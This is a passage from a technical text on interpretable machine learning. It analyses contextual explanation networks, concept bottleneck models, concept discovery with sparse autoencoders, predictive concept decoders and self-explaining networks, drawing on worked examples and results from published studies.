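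A context encoder cannot adopt this remedy directly, because the weights it generates are the predictor. A modeller could approximate it by grouping the contexts without using the class labels, for example into towns and villages, and then fitting one classifier to each group. The groups might still differ in how many of their members are poor, but training could not have made group membership encode the class. This would probably reduce accuracy somewhat, since the groups would no longer adapt to the task.

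### Many weights for one prediction

Suppose a case has the attributes x = (1, 1), and the model gives it log-odds of 2, a probability of 0.88. If we leave out the constant, any two weights that add up to 2 fit this output. With the weights (2, 0), a reader would conclude that the second attribute is irrelevant. With (0, 2), the first attribute would seem irrelevant, and with (5, −3), the second would look like strong evidence against the class.

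Many different sets of weights can give the same prediction for a single case. If all cases shared one set of weights, the other cases would rule out most of these possibilities. An encoder that generates weights for each case removes that check when the attributes come from the context, because each context c then occurs with only one list of attributes, x(c). Adding any vector v with v·x(c) = 0 to the weights θ(c) leaves the prediction unchanged. This holds for every input the model could receive, so more data of the same kind would not help identify the right weights. For example, an explanation of a digit in terms of 400 coarse pixels and a constant has 401 weights per class, which together only have to produce one score.

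This situation is common. Al-Shedivat and colleagues tested their networks on six data sets, and in five of them the attributes either come from the context or are identical to it. Only the Ugandan survey answers are separate from the context.

Data can determine the weights when the attributes vary while the context stays the same. Suppose there are many pairs of villages that look alike from above, and in each pair the log-odds are 2 for the village where both attributes are 1, and 1.5 for the village where only the first is 1. The first attribute then has a weight of 1.5 and the second 0.5. In practice, no two villages have identical images, so this reasoning depends on the encoder treating similar images alike. The individual weights also can't be determined this way if the two attributes always change together.

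A small dictionary helps because many cases share its atoms. With the atoms (4, 0) and (0, 1), for example, only one mixture gives log-odds of 2 at x = (1, 1). It puts a third of the attention on the first atom, which gives the weights 4/3 and 2/3. Training must also learn the atoms, but each atom has to fit all the cases that use it, and those cases have different attributes. In the Ugandan model, training estimates the 66 numbers in each of the two main vectors from perhaps 250 clusters. The resulting weights are still noisy, but they are much better determined than a separate set for each village would be.

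Penalties can also select among the possibilities, but they do so by convention:

| Weights | Sum of absolute values (L1) | Sum of squares (L2) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 4 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| (5, −3) | 8 | 34 |

The L1 penalty rules out (5, −3) but is the same for the other three. The L2 penalty is smallest for (1, 1), which splits the credit equally. Nothing in the data supports an equal split, so these weights are not evidence that the two attributes are equally important to the model.

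The choice even depends on the units. If someone records the second attribute in units half as large, x becomes (1, 2). The L1 penalty then puts all the weight on the second attribute, because a weight of 1 there contributes as much as a weight of 2 on the first. Putting all the attributes on a common scale removes this dependence on the units, but the choice of scale is also a convention.

*A Locally Adaptive Interpretable Regression* (2020) restricts the weights more tightly. The method first fits an ordinary linear regression, which gives each attribute a coefficient and a standard error that measures the coefficient's uncertainty. A neural network then adjusts the coefficients for each case, but only within their confidence intervals. If a coefficient is 1.2 and its standard error is 0.2, a 95 per cent interval allows values from about 0.8 to 1.6, which rules out weights like 5 and −3.

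Restricting coefficients to confidence intervals is a questionable limit for a model that should adapt to context. A confidence interval describes how precisely the data determine the average coefficient, not how much the coefficient differs between town and country. With enough data, the intervals become so narrow that the method turns into the plain linear regression it was meant to improve.

*LiD-GLM* (2026) deals with a related ambiguity in models that add a nonlinear part to a linear one. If both parts can express the same pattern, the linear coefficients are not unique. The method makes them unique by applying an orthogonalisation after training. This technique generally assigns everything a linear function could express to the linear part and leaves only the remainder to the nonlinear part. This is also a convention, but at least the reader knows which one applies. The paper names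 confidence intervals for the coefficients as a useful further tool, since even a unique coefficient can be uncertain.

Retraining is a simple test for any of these models. If ten networks trained from different random starting values are equally accurate but give quite different weights for the same village, an official shouldn't act on the weights from any one of them.

### When the context changes too

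Even a unique weight may not equal the effect of changing an attribute. Suppose a model has one attribute that is identical to the context, so x = c, and its encoder outputs θ(c) = c. The log-odds are then θ(c)·x = c². At c = 1 the weight is 1 but the slope of c² is 2, so a small increase in the attribute raises the log-odds about twice as much as the weight implies.

The product rule of calculus accounts for the difference. If both the weights and the attributes depend on a single number c, then

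d/dc [θ(c)·x(c)] = θ(c)·x′(c) + θ′(c)·x(c)

The generated weights describe only the first term, in which the attributes change and the weights stay fixed. They omit the other term, the change in the weights, and the resulting error grows with larger changes. Moving c from 1 to 2 raises the log-odds from 1 to 4, but keeping the weight fixed at its value for c = 1 would give a rise only to 2.

Correcting a wrong survey answer doesn't change the images or the weights, so the weights correctly predict the change in the log-odds. But if the village replaces its thatched roofs with iron, the survey answers change, and eventually the satellite images do too. The encoder may then generate different weights for water, electricity and everything else, so the weight on thatch doesn't predict how the model's answer will change.

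The problem is clearest in one of the two hospital datasets, where the same 50 variables serve as both context and attributes. Changing a patient's record from "no cancer" to "cancer" changes both the attribute and the encoder's input, which can alter all the weights. The weight on cancer therefore shows how the model used the diagnosis for that patient, but not how much lower the predicted risk would be without it.

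The linear form alone guarantees very little, because any function f(x) equals a weight f(x)/x times x whenever the attribute x is not zero. Marcinkevičs and Vogt likewise point out that self-explaining networks, which compute the weights from the attributes, are no more interpretable than an ordinary neural network without further restrictions. The self-explaining networks' designers added a penalty that keeps the output's slope with respect to each attribute close to that attribute's weight.

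Another remedy is to limit how fast the weights can change with the context. An encoder is L-Lipschitz if a one-unit change in the context changes the weights by at most L. The missing term θ′(c)·x(c) is then at most L times the size of x. In the example, L and x are both 1 at c = 1, which allows the full gap of 1 between weight and slope. With L = 0.1, the gap could be at most 0.1. Lowering L keeps the weights closer to the slopes but lets them vary less between cases, and at L = 0 every case would get the same weights.

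*LiD-GLM* makes this compromise explicit. It passes the terms of a linear model through invertible residual networks, which add to their input t a correction g(t) with a bounded Lipschitz constant. If that constant is 0.3, the slope of t + g(t) lies between 0.7 and 1.3, so after one such correction a coefficient of 2 stands for an effect between 1.4 and 2.6. The user chooses the bound before training and can compute the actual constants exactly afterwards. The model uses the same linear coefficients for every case, so it is less flexible than a context encoder, but readers know roughly how far to trust a coefficient as an effect.

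### Does LIME recover the generated weights?

The difference between weight and slope also affects a theorem about the post hoc method LIME. Al-Shedivat and colleagues claim that LIME, when applied to a contextual explanation network, recovers the weights that the network generated. Their sixth theorem assumes two classes, a linear explanation, a deterministic L-Lipschitz encoder, and altered cases close to the original. It also assumes that LIME fits log-odds instead of probabilities.

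The one-attribute example contradicts this claim. Near c = 1 the log-odds are c², and LIME fits a constant as well as a weight, so it finds a weight close to 2, whereas the network's own weight is 1. Taking the altered cases closer to the original doesn't remove this difference, because the slope of c² at c = 1 is exactly 2.

The theorem's proof assumes that the attributes and the context can be altered independently of each other, but the theorem's statement omits this assumption. The table shows its effect when each value can be 0.9 or 1.1.

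| How LIME alters the case | Average log-odds at x = 0.9 | Average log-odds at x = 1.1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context changes with the attribute | 0.81 | 1.21 | 2 |
| Context changes independently | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1 |

With independent changes, LIME does find the generated weight. To see why in general, write the log-odds of an altered case k as

xₖ·φ(cₖ) = x·φ(cₖ) + (xₖ − x)·φ(cₖ)

The term x·φ(cₖ) varies only with the altered context. If the context changes independently of the attributes, the term acts as random noise in LIME's fit and averages out. If they change together, LIME assigns the term's variation to the attributes. The proof avoids this by subtracting x from the attributes before computing the network's log-odds, which removes the term.

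The theorem is also formally weak because it guarantees only that the probability of an error larger than t goes to zero as t goes to infinity. This is true of any finite random error, including LIME's persistent error of 1 in the example. The proof contains a more informative bound, which improves as LIME takes more samples. A useful theorem would state the independence condition and show that the error itself shrinks as the altered contexts approach the original.

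With the Uganda data, LIME could easily change the survey answers independently of the images. The log-odds are then exactly linear in the answers, so LIME recovers the weights and no theorem is needed. Doing the same for a film review would mean giving the encoder one text and the classifier the topics of another. The network accepts such a pair, but no real review would produce it. If LIME instead removes words from the review, both inputs change, and its weights will generally differ from the generated ones. Both sets are valid, because LIME's weights describe how the prediction responds to edits of the text, and the generated weights describe how the last layer combined the topics.

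### Why this case got these weights

The official may accept that an unreliable water source counts towards poverty under M1 but still ask why the encoder selected M1 for this village. The answer depends on how the encoder works, and Al-Shedivat and colleagues concede that the encoder is still uninterpretable.

The researchers compared the encoder's choices with the urban and rural labels, calculated the share of households living in tenements under each vector, and correlated the selected vector with every survey answer. These comparisons show which places tend to get vector M1, but not what the encoder responded to in the images. They are also of little use for a village that doesn't fit the pattern.

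For future work, they suggest selecting the relevant part of the context or generating a rationale, a short extract from the input that is sufficient for the prediction. With film reviews, the encoder might have to generate its weights from two sentences that the reader can also see. But Jethani and colleagues found that networks that select extracts can learn to encode the class in their selection. The two sentences might therefore look like a reason for the prediction while serving as a signal of the class.

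Another option is to treat the encoder as an image classifier with the classes M1 and M2 and explain it with LIME or a map of influential pixels. This is a smaller problem than explaining the whole network, and it might show that the encoder responds to roads. But the official would again be looking at highlighted patches of a satellite image.

*A tree-based varying coefficient model* (2024) makes more progress by replacing the neural encoder with decision trees. It builds the function for each coefficient by adding trees one at a time, a procedure called gradient boosting, and can stop adding them to one coefficient while it continues with others. The model then calculates how important each context variable is to each coefficient. These scores might show, for instance, that the weight on a driver's age depends mainly on the region and hardly at all on the type of car. Variables with negligible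 scores are candidates for removal, which leaves less to explain.

On simulated and real data, the tree-based model predicted better than a standard linear model and ordinary gradient boosting, and about as well as LocalGLMnet, a neural network that also generates coefficients for each case. Readable coefficient functions therefore caused little or no loss of accuracy on these regression problems. But importance scores don't show whether a variable raises or lowers a coefficient, and they are informative only if the context variables have names, so a ranking of 4,096 unnamed image features would not be useful.

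Encoders are most transparent when people can understand the context directly. In the Beijing housing model of Thompson and colleagues, the context is just longitude and latitude, so a map of each weight shows everything the encoder does. An official in Uganda could have a similarly transparent encoder if it used the number of buildings, the length of the roads and the distance to the nearest town, but another network would first have to extract those quantities from the images.

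## Predicting human-named concepts from the raw input

Many tasks supply only the raw input, such as a knee X-ray without a list of findings or a photograph of a bird without a note of its wing colour. These tasks need a concept encoder, a network that extracts readable quantities from the input. The usual design is the concept bottleneck model. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name, although other researchers had built similar models for faces and animals in 2009.

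The model makes a prediction in two steps:

z = g(u), y = f(z)

The concept encoder g turns the raw input u into k concept values, and the classifier f turns those values into the class. Because f has no other input, u can affect the class only through the k values. The weights of f are usually the same for every case, unlike in the Ugandan model, though some later models also generate them for each case.

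The 2009 models became less popular because end-to-end neural networks were more accurate. Koh and colleagues showed how to convert such a network into a bottleneck model. The developer resizes one layer to k neurons, one for each concept, and adds a training loss that ties each neuron to its concept. Training requires concept labels as well as class labels, but the trained model needs only the image to classify a new case.

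### Independent, sequential and joint training

Let z* stand for the concept labels, L_C for the error on a concept and L_Y for the error on the class. Independent training fits the two parts separately:

- g minimises Σᵢ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(uᵢ), z*ᵢⱼ)
- f minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(z*ᵢ), yᵢ)

Sequential training fits g in the same way, but then trains f on the concepts that g predicts:

- f minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(g(uᵢ)), yᵢ)

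Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

Σᵢ [L_Y(f(g(uᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(uᵢ), z*ᵢⱼ)]

Suppose g often misclassifies brown wings as red. After independent training, f weights "red wing" as if it were always correct, because f was trained only on correct labels. With sequential training, f learns to give the unreliable concept less weight. Joint training can also change g so that the "red wing" value better distinguishes species, even if it matches the label less well.

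The number λ limits how far the concepts can drift from their labels. As λ approaches zero, the labels stop affecting training and the model becomes an ordinary network with a narrow layer. A very large λ gives much the same result as sequential training.

### Correcting a concept

A person who notices a wrong concept can replace it (an intervention), and the model then recomputes the class. In an invented example, a bottleneck model chooses between two species, and f is linear with no constant terms.

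| Concept | Predicted value | Weight for red-winged blackbird | Weight for yellow-headed blackbird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red on the wing | 0.2 | 4 | −2 |
| Yellow head | 0.6 | −3 | 4 |
| Black back | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The red-winged blackbird scores 0.8 − 1.8 + 0.9 = −0.1, and the yellow-headed blackbird scores −0.4 + 2.4 + 0.9 = 2.9. The model therefore gives the yellow-headed species a probability of 95 per cent. A birdwatcher sees a red patch that the encoder missed in the shade and changes the first value from 0.2 to 1. The scores become 3.1 and 1.3, and the red-winged species' probability rises to 86 per cent. If the birdwatcher also sets "yellow head" to 0, it rises to 99.8 per cent.

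The procedure is harder when f takes logits as input, the unbounded scores that a model converts into probabilities, as in the sequential and joint bird models of Koh and colleagues. No finite logit corresponds to a probability of exactly 1, so they used the 95th percentile of a concept's logits in the training data for "yes" and the 5th for "no". This choice is somewhat arbitrary and can fail for rare concepts. If only 3 per cent of the photographs show a property, even the 95th percentile is probably a score typical of birds without it.

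Koh and colleagues also changed related concepts together. A person who reports a red wing rules out other main wing colours, so one answer sets all the concepts for main wing colour.

An intervention changes a value inside the model rather than anything in the world. For example, swelling may help predict arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can then make the predicted grade more accurate, but reducing a patient's swelling would not change the arthritis.

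### Birds and knees

In 2020, Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. The bird data contain 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes as concepts. The knee data contain 36,369 examples, and the model grades the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3. The ten knee concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, come from radiologists.

The knee errors below are root mean square errors, which measure the typical distance from the correct grade.

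| Model | Knee error | Birds misidentified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5 |
| Multitask network | 0.425 | 16.2 |

The standard network was trained without concept labels. The multitask network also learned to predict the concepts, but as a separate output. Koh and colleagues describe the bottleneck models' errors as comparable to the standard network's. That is fair for the knee task, but the independent and sequential models misidentified about 6.5 more birds per hundred than the standard network did.

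On the knee data, the bottleneck models did slightly better than the standard network. The extra labels probably explain much of this lead, because the multitask network did nearly as well without a bottleneck. The task also suits the design unusually well, since radiologists use these findings to assign the grade.

Fewer examples were sometimes enough. With about a quarter of the knee data, the sequential model matched the standard network trained on all of it. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation for linear regression with many training examples, where the excess error is the error beyond unavoidable noise:

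(excess error of independent bottleneck) / (excess error of standard model) ≤ ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

Here d is the number of inputs, and σ_C² and σ_Y² are the noise in the concepts and in the outcome. With 1,000 inputs, 10 concepts, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the standard model's excess error. If the concepts are as noisy as the outcome, the bound rises to about a half.

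The derivation assumes that the outcome depends on the input only through the named concepts. If the list leaves out something important, the advantage may disappear. *Concept frustration* (2026) likewise notes that bottlenecks built on modern foundation models may be less accurate than a black box when the task depends strongly on unnamed concepts.

The concept predictions looked accurate. The independent and sequential bird models got 3.4 per cent of the attributes wrong, or about four out of 112 per photograph. A linear model that predicted the attributes from the internal activity of the already trained standard network got 9.3 per cent wrong. Someone who knows in advance which concepts matter should therefore train the network to predict them rather than try to recover them later.

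The bird labels make this result less impressive than it sounds. Because the original labels were noisy, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wing". The labels therefore describe the species, not the individual photograph. An encoder could score well by recognising a crow and outputting the attributes of crows, whereas the model appears to infer the species from the attributes.

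Interventions reduced the errors substantially in simulations that took the correct concept values from the labels. On the knee data, correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the bird data, a large gain required correcting several groups of concepts, partly because the team chose the groups at random. The team acknowledges that the bird figures are optimistic, because a real person would make mistakes and birds of the same species differ.

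The training method mattered too. The independent knee model did slightly worse than the others without corrections but best when all ten concepts were correct, which fits its training on correct labels. A joint knee model with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse after corrections because its classifier had learned to use concept values that no longer matched their names.

Interventions on the knees also worked less well when f was linear than when it was a small three-layer network. Koh and colleagues could not explain why. This makes it harder to have both a readable last step and effective corrections, because the three-layer network is harder to read than a linear f.

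In a further test, the team pasted each bird species onto its own type of background, such as a forest path, and then switched the backgrounds for the test photographs. The standard network misidentified 62.7 per cent of the birds, while the bottleneck models misidentified 48 to 50 per cent. Several species share each concept, so it appears against several backgrounds in training, and the encoder is less likely to rely on any one of them.

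### Concepts as a separate output

The multitask network identified birds more accurately than any bottleneck. It also predicts concepts, but only as an auxiliary output, like the roof material in the poverty example, so correcting a concept doesn't change the predicted species. If a designer instead feeds both the concepts and the image to the classifier, a correction has some effect, but the classifier may still get the old value directly from the image.

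Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*, tie the concepts and the class together through the training loss:

L = L_Y(ŷ, y) + α L_R(û, u) + β L_F(s(z), ŷ)

The main network makes the prediction ŷ. A concept encoder branches off from its features and outputs z. A decoder rebuilds the image from z as û, and L_R penalises the difference between û and the original. A second classifier s predicts the class from the concepts alone, and the fidelity loss L_F penalises disagreement between that prediction and ŷ.

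Even when s agrees with the main network, the concepts may not be the reason for ŷ. LIME has the same weakness. Suppose the main network recognises polar bears by the snow around them, while s recognises them from the concepts "white" and "furry". Both give the right answer for every bear in the snow, so the fidelity loss is low. An explanation in terms of fur would still be wrong, and a photograph of a bear on grass might reveal the error.

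With concept labels, the framework correctly classified 85.7 per cent of images in a set of 50 animal classes, compared with 81.6 per cent for a concept bottleneck model. On birds, the figures were 65.3 and 64.2 per cent. The framework's figures measure only the main network, so they show that a network can gain a concept output and stay accurate. The bottleneck model's figures include the accuracy lost by predicting through the concepts. A like-for-like comparison would use the accuracy of s.

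An auxiliary output can affect the predicted class and still lack a human meaning. Palacio, Engler and colleagues (2021), in *Contextual Classification Using Self-Supervised Auxiliary Models for Deep Neural Networks*, added a branch that predicts which group of classes an image belongs to. An algorithm forms the groups from the mistakes of an earlier network. The final prediction can be made by multiplying each class score by the score for its group, so a change in the auxiliary output can change the predicted class.

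Palacio and colleagues compared putting similar-looking classes in the same group with putting them in different groups. Separating them worked slightly better with 10 or 20 groups. A group of unrelated classes can therefore help accuracy, but telling a user that an image belongs to it explains very little.

### Where concepts come from

Expert labels give concepts the clearest meaning, but they are expensive. In *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge*, Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues reduced this cost for a model that detects fraudulent payments. They used a retailer's existing rule-based system, and specialists helped link its rules to concepts. For instance, a rule that fires when a customer has tried several cards in a week was linked to "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment". With about 300 such links, the team labelled 9.3 million transactions automatically.

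Automatic labels have the same gaps as the rules that produce them, and these rules rarely covered signs of a legitimate payment, such as a good customer history. Three fraud analysts therefore labelled another 1,561 transactions by hand, and further training on their labels improved the concept predictions by about 14 per cent. The model feeds its concepts into the decision, as a bottleneck does, but Balayan and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee that the network uses the concepts' meaning.

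A language model can supply the concepts where no expert or rule book is available. A developer asks it what distinguishes each class, and a second model that handles both images and text labels each image with the concepts it shows. But the language model generates its list without access to the data. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, found that lists for photographs of skin lesions included "warm to the touch" and "medical report". No network can learn skin temperature from an ordinary photograph. A bottleneck may still gain accuracy from such a concept through leakage, in which the concept's value carries class information unrelated to its name.

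Reconstruction needs no concept labels. In the framework of Sarkar and colleagues, the decoder can rebuild the image only if the concepts retain enough information about it. They also tried rotating images and having the network predict the angle from the concepts. Without concept labels, accuracy on animal images was 81.0 per cent, 4.7 points lower than with them.

These concepts have no names, so a reader has to look at the images that produce the highest values for a concept and guess what they have in common. A good reconstruction also does not guarantee useful concepts, because reconstructing a photograph depends heavily on things like the colour of the sky, which may have nothing to do with the class.

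### Concepts found in a trained network

A trained classifier may already have learned properties that a person would recognise, as the poverty network's filters for roads and farmland suggest. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) extracted such properties from CLIP, a network that links images with text, and named them automatically. De Santis and colleagues, at MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan, extended the idea to ordinary image classifiers in a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference. Their method has four steps.

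1. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few active units, decomposes the trained classifier's internal activity. If a is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes hidden values h = ReLU(Wₑᵀ(a − b) + bₑ), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and rebuilds a from h. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus λ‖h‖₁, which keeps most of the hidden values at zero.
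2. GPT-4.1, a language model that also accepts images, names each hidden unit. It receives ten images that activate the unit strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it.
3. GPT-4.1 then labels up to about 1,000 images for each concept as showing it or not.
4. These labels train a new concept layer on top of the original network, whose own weights stay fixed. A sparse linear classifier predicts the class from the concept scores.

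The autoencoder's units already have names, but each name is only a guess about what the unit responds to. The third step trains new concept scores on images that match each name, which should make the scores reflect the names more accurately.

The method produced 278 concepts for the bird data, 73 for skin lesions and 2,648 for ImageNet, a collection of everyday images in 1,000 classes. Naming and labelling cost about 16 US cents per concept, or roughly 44 dollars for the birds and 420 dollars for ImageNet.

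To keep explanations short, the team adjusts the sparsity of the classifier until it takes five concepts, on average over all images and classes, to cover 95 per cent of the total contribution to a class. A concept's contribution is the absolute value of its score times its weight. For example, if the contributions are 4, 3, 1.5, 1, 0.3 and 0.2, the four largest add up to 9.5 out of 10, so four concepts cover 95 per cent of the total.

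MIT's news article about the work, *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* (2026), describes this as a restriction to only five concepts for each prediction. In the paper's looser definition, five is an average, so some predictions use more, and smaller contributions make up the remaining 5 per cent. The average also includes all the classes that the model didn't choose, so the explanation of the chosen class could typically be longer.

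The table compares accuracy at an average of five contributing concepts. The black box is the network that supplied the concepts.

| Model | Birds (%) | Skin lesions (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 76.67 | 79.37 | 76.15 |
| Concepts found in the network | 73.70 | 72.75 | 72.18 |
| Concepts from a language model, labels from an object detector | 69.12 | 64.55 | not feasible |
| Concepts from a language model, labels derived from CLIP | 58.08 | 61.44 | 62.20 |

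The network's own concepts clearly outperform those from a language model, but they still trail the black box by 3 points on birds, 4 on ImageNet and 6.6 on skin lesions, the one medical task. De Santis told MIT that uninterpretable models still outperform the team's own. The black boxes are also fairly small networks, so the figures don't show how much performance a bottleneck would lose with the best image models of 2026.

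It is harder to judge how well the concepts match their names. On held-out images, the concept scores agreed well with GPT-4.1's labels, with an average AUC of 90 per cent for the birds. But those labels can be wrong. GPT-4.1 agreed with human labels for 293 bird attributes 69 per cent of the time. Showing it one image at a time instead of 25 raised this to 74 per cent, but would have increased the labelling cost for ImageNet from 370 to 9,250 dollars. The human labels are also noisy, so GPT-4.1's true error rate is uncertain.

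Some names were doubtful too. For ordinary moles, the model used concepts about skin tone, probably because highlighting the skin around a mole led GPT-4.1 to describe the skin. In another case, the readable last step helped trace a mistaken diagnosis of basal cell carcinoma to a wrongly detected concept, "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept to zero produced the correct diagnosis.

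*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines bottleneck models by intermediate concepts that are "ideally human-understandable". The word "ideally" matters because a value may not mean what its name does, whether a person or a language model chose the name.

### Predictive concept decoders

Concepts can also help explain a language model that was not built with a concept bottleneck. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to answer questions about the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters.

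For each token (a word or part of a word), an encoder receives 4,096 activations from one of the subject's layers and scores them against a dictionary of 32,768 concepts. It keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero:

a′ = W₂ · TopK(W₁a + b)

W₁ computes the scores, and W₂ converts the remaining ones into a form that the second model, the decoder, can process. The decoder is a copy of the subject with a small set of additional trainable weights. It receives a′ and a question in ordinary language, but not the original activations. Because the encoder doesn't receive the question, it can't select concepts to suit the question and has to provide a description that is useful for many questions.

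Training starts with web text because labelled explanations are scarce. The encoder processes the subject's activations for a short passage, and the decoder predicts the words that follow, so the text already contains the correct answers. Huang and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained the decoder on questions about what the subject had assumed about a user. The concepts have no names until after training, when a separate automated system describes each one based on the passages that activate it most.

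One test used Llama's familiar mistake of answering that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When Huang and colleagues asked the decoder which non-numerical concepts were involved, its answers included times and dates in about 30 per cent of cases. Concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90 per cent of cases. The error makes sense if Llama treats the numbers as dates, since 11 September comes after 9 September.

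The two percentages are not fully independent evidence, because the decoder bases its answers on the same concepts. The date concepts might also be active for comparisons that Llama gets right. Earlier work by Meng and colleagues provides stronger support, because they found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrected the mistake.

On some harder questions, the decoder did better when the team removed the bottleneck, but its answers then no longer rested on a short list of concepts that someone could check. More training data made the concepts easier to interpret, but the improvement levelled off at around 100 million tokens. An ordinary sparse autoencoder with 50 active concepts eventually produced more interpretable ones. *Scalable end-to-end interpretability*, a post about the research, defends sparse concepts mainly because people can inspect them.

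A predictive concept decoder is a post hoc method. Its concepts constrain the decoder's answers but don't affect Llama's, so correcting a concept would change the explanation without fixing Llama's original mistake. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a model that uses concepts to compute its own output. Just before the final layer, the model expresses its internal state as concept values and rebuilds the state from them, so changing a concept can change the text it produces.

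## Choosing weights or rules over predicted concepts

A concept bottleneck model usually applies the same weights to its concepts in every case. A contextual explanation network varies the weights but needs someone to supply the attributes. Several models combine the two mechanisms. One part predicts concepts from the raw input, and another uses the same input to choose the weights or rules applied to those concepts. A bird classifier of this kind could rely on wing colour in most photographs and on head colour when a branch hides the wing.

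### Self-explaining networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, computed the score for a class as a weighted sum in which both the weights and the concepts depend on the input:

s(u) = θ(u)·z(u)

A concept encoder outputs the concepts z, and a second, usually larger network outputs their weights θ. The explanation is the list of concepts with their weights. As with any context encoder, these weights would mean little without further constraints.

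Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore added a penalty. If θ were a list of fixed numbers, a small change in the input could affect the score only through the concepts. The chain rule would then give the score's gradient, its slope with respect to every input number, as θᵀJ(u), where J(u) holds the slope of each concept with respect to each input number. The penalty is the distance between this value and the true gradient:

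L_θ = ‖∇s(u) − θ(u)ᵀJ(u)‖

Training minimises the sum of the classification loss, λL_θ and a term for learning the concepts. L_θ is the size of the product-rule term that comes from changes in the weights, which the generated weights omit. In the earlier example with a score of c², the penalty at c = 1 would be 1.

If the penalty were zero, a small change in the input that didn't change the concepts wouldn't change the score either, so the model would behave like a true bottleneck near that input. Each weight would also equal the slope of the score with respect to its concept, if the concepts can vary separately.

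Even then, the weights need not be steady. Suppose that two concepts both have the value 1 for every image in a small neighbourhood, while the weights change across it from (2, 0) to (0, 2). The score is 2 throughout, so the penalty is zero, yet the explanation has switched from one concept to the other. The formal definition that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give is stricter and rules this out. It requires that near each case u₀

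‖θ(u) − θ(u₀)‖ ≤ L ‖z(u) − z(u₀)‖

for some number L. Training uses only the penalty, as a stand-in for this condition.

The penalty reduced accuracy on handwritten digits only slightly, from 99.1 per cent without it to 98.7 per cent at the strongest setting. Accuracy on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 was 78.6 per cent, compared with roughly 91 per cent for the contextual explanation networks, although the two teams used different image networks.

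In these image experiments, the network learned its concepts by reconstruction, so they had no names. One digit concept seemed to represent diagonal strokes, which are common in sevens. Another consisted largely of stylised twos, which explains little about why an image is a 2 beyond saying that it looks like one.

### Steady weights, unsteady concepts

In Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's tests, the explanations were much more stable than those of LIME and other post hoc methods. However, their measure divides the change in the weights by the change in the concepts, so when the network learns its own concepts, unstable concept values make the model look more stable.

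Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, exploited this weakness. They altered an image of a 9, changing no pixel by more than 0.3, until its concept values resembled those of a 2. The network still classified it as a 9. The attack usually worked on test images, even when the network's weights were fixed and so automatically met any stability condition on θ.

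The weights hardly changed during the attack, which Zheng and colleagues had not expected and could not explain. One possible reason is that the weights carried much of the information about the class. If the weights for a 9 still produce the answer 9 when the concepts look like those of a 2, the concepts cannot be contributing much. The attack searched for such cases, so it does not show how often they occur with ordinary images. Shuffling the concept values between ordinary images would be a simple way to measure this.

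### Attributes that count together

Context can also affect an attribute's contribution when all the weights are fixed. Marcos, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Contextual Semantic Interpretability*, predicted how scenic people would find photographs of Great Britain, on a scale from 1 to 10. Their network first estimates 102 attributes and then combines them into groups:

gᵢ = Πⱼ zⱼ^Gᵢⱼ, with every Gᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ = 1

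The value of a group is a weighted geometric mean of its attributes' values, which works like a soft "and". Suppose a group gives half its weight to "snow" and half to "rugged". If both attributes are 0.9, so is the group. If "rugged" drops to 0.1, the group drops to 0.3, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. Snow therefore adds more to the score in a rugged scene than in a flat one, even though the matrix G is the same for every photograph.

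The predicted rating is 4.43, the average in the training data, plus the contributions of the K groups that matter most in the photograph. Of 150 possible groups, only nine contributed more than half a point, and together they used 27 attributes. A reader can study this whole last stage on one page.

The team measured accuracy with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the model ranks the photographs in the same order as the public and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. With K = 5, the model reached 0.609, compared with 0.645 for an ordinary image network. On 1.7 million Flickr photographs, the two did about equally well, and Marcos and colleagues suggest that the ordinary network's lead came partly from overfitting. Those photographs had no ratings, though, so the team averaged the predictions over squares on a map and compared them with a map of the original ratings. This test is less demanding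 because averaging hides errors on single photographs.

The explanations helped to trace mistakes. The public had rated one photograph with graffiti 2.1, but the model gave it a high rating because it detected rugged terrain and had no attribute for graffiti. The ordinary network made the same mistake, predicting 6.7, but its prediction came with no explanation.

It is less certain that the attributes kept their meaning. Their labels came from a different collection of photographs, so the team could not measure the attributes' accuracy on the British ones. τ was 0.468 before the whole network was trained on the scenic ratings, and some of the later gain may come from attribute values shifting away from what their names describe and towards "scenic".

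### Concepts as vectors

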